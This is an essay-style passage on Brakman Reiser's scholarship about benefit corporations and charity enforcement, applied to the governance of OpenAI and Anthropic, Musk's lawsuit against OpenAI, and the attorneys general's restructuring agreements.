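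Brakman Reiser "wholeheartedly" agrees with Dorff about reinforcement, which is much warmer than anything she and Dean wrote in 2014. She remains unsure whether the legal forms increase the number of companies with a social mission. Dorff's argument is sound for a committed board, but it doesn't address the worry investors and founders have that the other side will stop caring about the mission.

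In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, another essay on Dorff's book, Jones expects this to happen sooner or later in any enterprise that depends on profit-seekers. His example is OpenAI, which was still a charity in a joint venture with investors when he wrote, so it is only indirect evidence about benefit corporations.

The number of benefit corporations is hard to determine. The Grunin Center reports that 42 states and the District of Columbia now allow them, but its researchers could check public records in only 13 jurisdictions, where they found close to 7,000. Colorado had 3,057 of these, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. Delaware, which probably has many, publishes no usable list. New legislation has almost stopped. State legislators nationwide introduced only three social enterprise bills in 2025, and Mississippi's attempt to adopt the benefit corporation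 failed for the ninth year in a row. The researchers can't yet tell whether the market is full or people have lost interest.

Brakman Reiser predicted in 2011 that weak enforcement would put investors off, but we can't tell from the counts whether she was right. Most benefit corporations are small or medium-sized, which fits her prediction. But Anthropic and OpenAI have raised very large sums as PBCs, so weak protection for a mission doesn't deter every investor, and those who mainly want profit may prefer it.

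In her more recent work, including *Trust and Scale in Global Social Enterprise Law* (SSIR, 2024), Brakman Reiser treats this as a choice between trust and scale. American benefit corporations put no special limit on what investors can take out, which helps them raise money and grow. Britain's community interest companies must cap dividends, reserve their assets for the community, and answer to a regulator who can remove their directors. Romania requires social enterprises to put a fixed share of their profits into their social purpose. Such rules give the public more reason to trust a company but drive away investors who want only profit. Brakman Reiser doesn't claim to know which approach will do more good. Some countries have begun to make up for the lost investment with public contracts, tax benefits or direct funding, which American benefit corporations almost never get.

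## Her comment on OpenAI and the use of her work on AI companies

Brakman Reiser commented on OpenAI in March 2024, when a charity still controlled the whole business. OpenAI has since reorganised, and Anthropic never had that structure.

### How the two companies are set up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation funded by donations. In 2019 it formed a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and investors accepted a cap on their profits. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the nonprofit would share in the profits only after investors and employees had received more than $250 billion. Between 2019 and early 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion and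 could receive up to $92 billion in return. Most of that limit was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats this as a sign that employees and suppliers with a stake in the profits can overpower a board that does not answer to shareholders.

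In October 2025, OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors.

Anthropic is also a PBC, and its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Under its 2024 charter, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the five directors once Anthropic has raised enough money. Investors elect one director, and the common stockholders, who are mostly founders and employees, elect another. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

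| | OpenAI in 2024 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the business's directors? | The nonprofit's board | The OpenAI Foundation | Mostly the trust |
| What can investors earn? | Profits up to a ceiling | Profits without a ceiling | Profits without a ceiling |
| Who can usually sue over the mission? | The nonprofit's directors and the attorney general | For the Foundation, its directors and the attorney general; for the company, holders of enough shares | For the company, holders of enough shares; for the trust, Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders |

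### The ProMarket comment

Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024. Among other things, he accused its directors of breaching their fiduciary duty by letting its assets, including his own gifts, be used for private profit. OpenAI was charging for its GPT-4 model, planned to license future technology to Microsoft, and had given Microsoft an observer's seat on its board.

Brakman Reiser took no side on whether Musk was right, but thought he was "surely the wrong person" to bring the claim. Usually only a charity's other directors and the state attorney general can sue its directors, and Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. People who know business law tend to assume that an unhappy donor can sue too, as an unhappy shareholder can sue a company's directors.

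In her view, his donations made no difference, because money given to a charity no longer belongs to the donor. She allowed an exception for donors whose gift agreements let them sue over how the charity uses the gift. Someone who bought Marlow Lab a testing machine under such an agreement could sue if the lab misused it. But even that donor could not sue over Marlow's failure to keep serving poor families, because a large gift doesn't give the donor authority to judge a charity's purpose.

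She thinks these limits protect charities. Many have divisive missions, and without the limits their opponents could wear them down with lawsuits. Competitors could also sue to extract value from them, and charities would find it harder to recruit good directors.

The limits leave most enforcement to attorneys general. Brakman Reiser wrote that OpenAI's directors and officers "may have crossed the line" in commercialising its technology, and that an attorney general should act if they had. She doubted that one would, because attorneys general are short of money and the case would pit them against a huge industry and perhaps several angry billionaires. She called for "creative solutions" to weak enforcement across the nonprofit sector but didn't propose any.

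Anupam Chander of Georgetown University, whose comment ran beside Brakman Reiser's, thought the claim itself was weak. OpenAI's founding certificate commits it to benefiting the public, and millions of people were using the free version of ChatGPT. A nonprofit can sell things to fund its work, and OpenAI needed far more money than donors had offered. The certificate mentions open-source technology only "when applicable", and OpenAI might have had safety reasons for keeping its best models closed.

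If Chander is right, it matters less that no one may sue. But he didn't discuss a firmer passage in the certificate, which bars OpenAI from operating for anyone's private gain. It is harder to say whether the for-profit side broke that promise than whether ChatGPT benefits the public.

### Musk's standing in court

Musk dropped the first suit in June 2024 and filed a larger one in federal court in August. Other law professors also thought his position as a donor was weak. Luís Calderón Gómez of Cardozo Law School told Fortune (2024) that American law gives donors little recourse, though he thought the added claims might improve Musk's chances. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

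Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers partly agreed. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) dismissed a self-dealing claim that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, had brought against the directors under a California statute that limits who may sue. Neither was still a member, director or officer of OpenAI, and the attorney general hadn't answered their request for permission to sue. The limit she applied is close to the rule Brakman Reiser had described.

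But the judge let Musk pursue a different claim, for breach of a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone, called the settlor, hands over property for a charitable purpose. The judge declined to block OpenAI's restructuring in the meantime. Musk had emails but no contract or gift document, and the judge considered it a toss-up whether he had created a trust.

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk lacked standing because he had not made the cash donations himself. He had given about $38 million through donor-advised funds and another charity, which owned the money before it reached OpenAI. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026 because the sponsors had made the gifts that Musk recommended. That fits Brakman Reiser and Dean's account of how these funds work in practice.

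The January order also conflicts with what Brakman Reiser wrote about donors and missions. In 2005 a California court allowed a donor to sue over a restricted gift, and the American Law Institute's current restatement of trust law lets settlors enforce charitable trusts, which its 1959 version did not. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can, even if the charity already pursues that purpose. The judge's example was a gift to a hospital for medical research. Musk could therefore try to prove that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, and if he proved it, he would in effect be suing over the charity's mission.

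The choice of state law mattered. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Delaware doesn't let donors sue to enforce directors' duties. Gonzalez Rogers applied California law because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets there. Brakman Reiser was right about the usual American rule, but too confident that it would keep Musk out of court. However, these are one trial judge's rulings, which other courts don't have to follow.

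Musk's conduct supports her worry about competitors. He founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025, he offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of investors, while asking the court to stop OpenAI from transferring those assets to a for-profit business.

His suit did, however, bring out evidence about OpenAI's founders. In November 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "it was a lie" if they switched to a for-profit form three months later. An attorney general can also investigate a charity, but Brakman Reiser worried that one might choose not to.

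### The verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. The deadline was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Because Musk had filed in August 2024, a three-year deadline could bar his claims if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent Musk terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit. He said he learned the full extent only in 2023, when OpenAI announced its $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

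The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

So nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, emphasised this in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, though the judge suggested he would find it hard to win.

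In *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, Philanthropy Roundtable complains that the case left questions about donors' intentions unanswered. Musk's defeat suggests that lawsuits by donors are a poor substitute for public enforcement. He could afford years of litigation and had unusually good evidence of what the founders had told him, yet he didn't get a ruling on the central question. Most donors have less money and know less about what happens inside the charity.

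### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California acted by negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings announced that she would not object to the plan, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

OpenAI agreed that the Foundation would keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, a stricter rule than the balancing Delaware law normally requires of a PBC's board. A Foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

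OpenAI presents the result as a gain for charity. In a January 2026 statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, it called the Foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever". That is plausible, since OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when it reorganised, but a foundation's wealth doesn't ensure that it supervises a company well.

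Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control illusory, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board tried to in 2023 by firing Altman, but it couldn't keep him out.

The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not also serve on the company's board, and the rest can serve on both. If most of the Foundation's directors also run the company, they have to judge their own decisions.

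The agreements address part of Brakman Reiser's worry. She had doubted that even one attorney general would try to take on such a powerful company, but two did and got binding terms. Their task was easier because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure, so they could bargain without the cost of a trial. In March 2024 she was asking whether an attorney general would sue the directors over what they had already done, and the agreements don't settle whether those directors breached their duties. Someone also has to enforce the new terms for years, which depends on the budgets and priorities of the same two offices.

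Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, described another possibility in *Emergency pod*, an interview about the judge's March 2025 order. She said the judge could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public if the judge thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons. This could be one of the creative solutions Brakman Reiser wanted. It would get around a reluctant attorney general without letting every donor and competitor sue, though someone would still have to bring a case first.

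### Who cites her work on AI companies

Few writers on AI companies are known to have cited her. The clearest examples are a student blog post and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter.

Yolles (2025), on the *American University Business Law Review*'s website, cites the ProMarket page in three consecutive notes. He uses it to support his claims that OpenAI's mission statement is too vague for Musk to enforce, that OpenAI could therefore argue it had followed the statement, and that millions of people use its free chatbot. All three points come from Chander's half of the page. Yolles doesn't discuss Brakman Reiser's argument about standing, so the citations are little evidence of her influence.

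*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites two articles she wrote with Dean, "Hunting Stag with FLY Paper" (2013) and "Financing the Benefit Corporation" (2017). It first cites both as examples of writing on corporate purpose that concentrates on companies with many scattered shareholders. The 2013 article is an odd example, because its main proposal is a contract between a founder and a small group of lenders.

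The second citation is more substantial. The chapter suggests that AI start-ups could raise money with FLY paper, the cheap loan that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Start-ups usually pay scarce engineers and computing suppliers partly in shares, which gives these engineers and suppliers a reason to push for profit. With money from FLY paper, a company could pay them in cash instead. If the loan converted, any shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, so they would have less reason to press for a change of mission.

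This would be difficult at OpenAI's scale. If conversion gave the lenders half the company, existing shareholders would still gain if dropping the mission more than doubled the company's value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so investors could easily imagine gains that large. At the interest rates in the Marlow example, lenders would also give up $600 million a year on a loan of $10 billion, the amount Microsoft committed in 2023. The chapter identifies the shortage of lenders willing to accept such terms as the main obstacle.

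Elsewhere the chapter makes arguments close to hers without citing her. It cites a 1985 article by James Fishman for the rule that usually only directors and the attorney general can sue over a charity's fiduciary duties. Its discussion of directors' duties relies on the American Law Institute's Restatement on charitable nonprofits, which does not list her as a reporter. It cites more recent scholars for doubts about whether anyone can hold a PBC's directors to its mission, although she had raised this problem about benefit corporations in 2011.

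The chapter most closely resembles Brakman Reiser's work in its discussion of Anthropic. The company's legal advisers say that Anthropic and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chapter objects that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but probably not trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable. Brakman Reiser had made much the same criticism of benefit corporations.

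Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, are more optimistic about organisations without shareholder control. They argue that a shared purpose can motivate managers and employees and partly replace shareholder oversight. They also describe Anthropic's trust as charitable, while the *Harvard Law Review* chapter treats it as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue. The difference could matter a great deal in a dispute, because an attorney general can enforce a charitable trust even when every stockholder is content.
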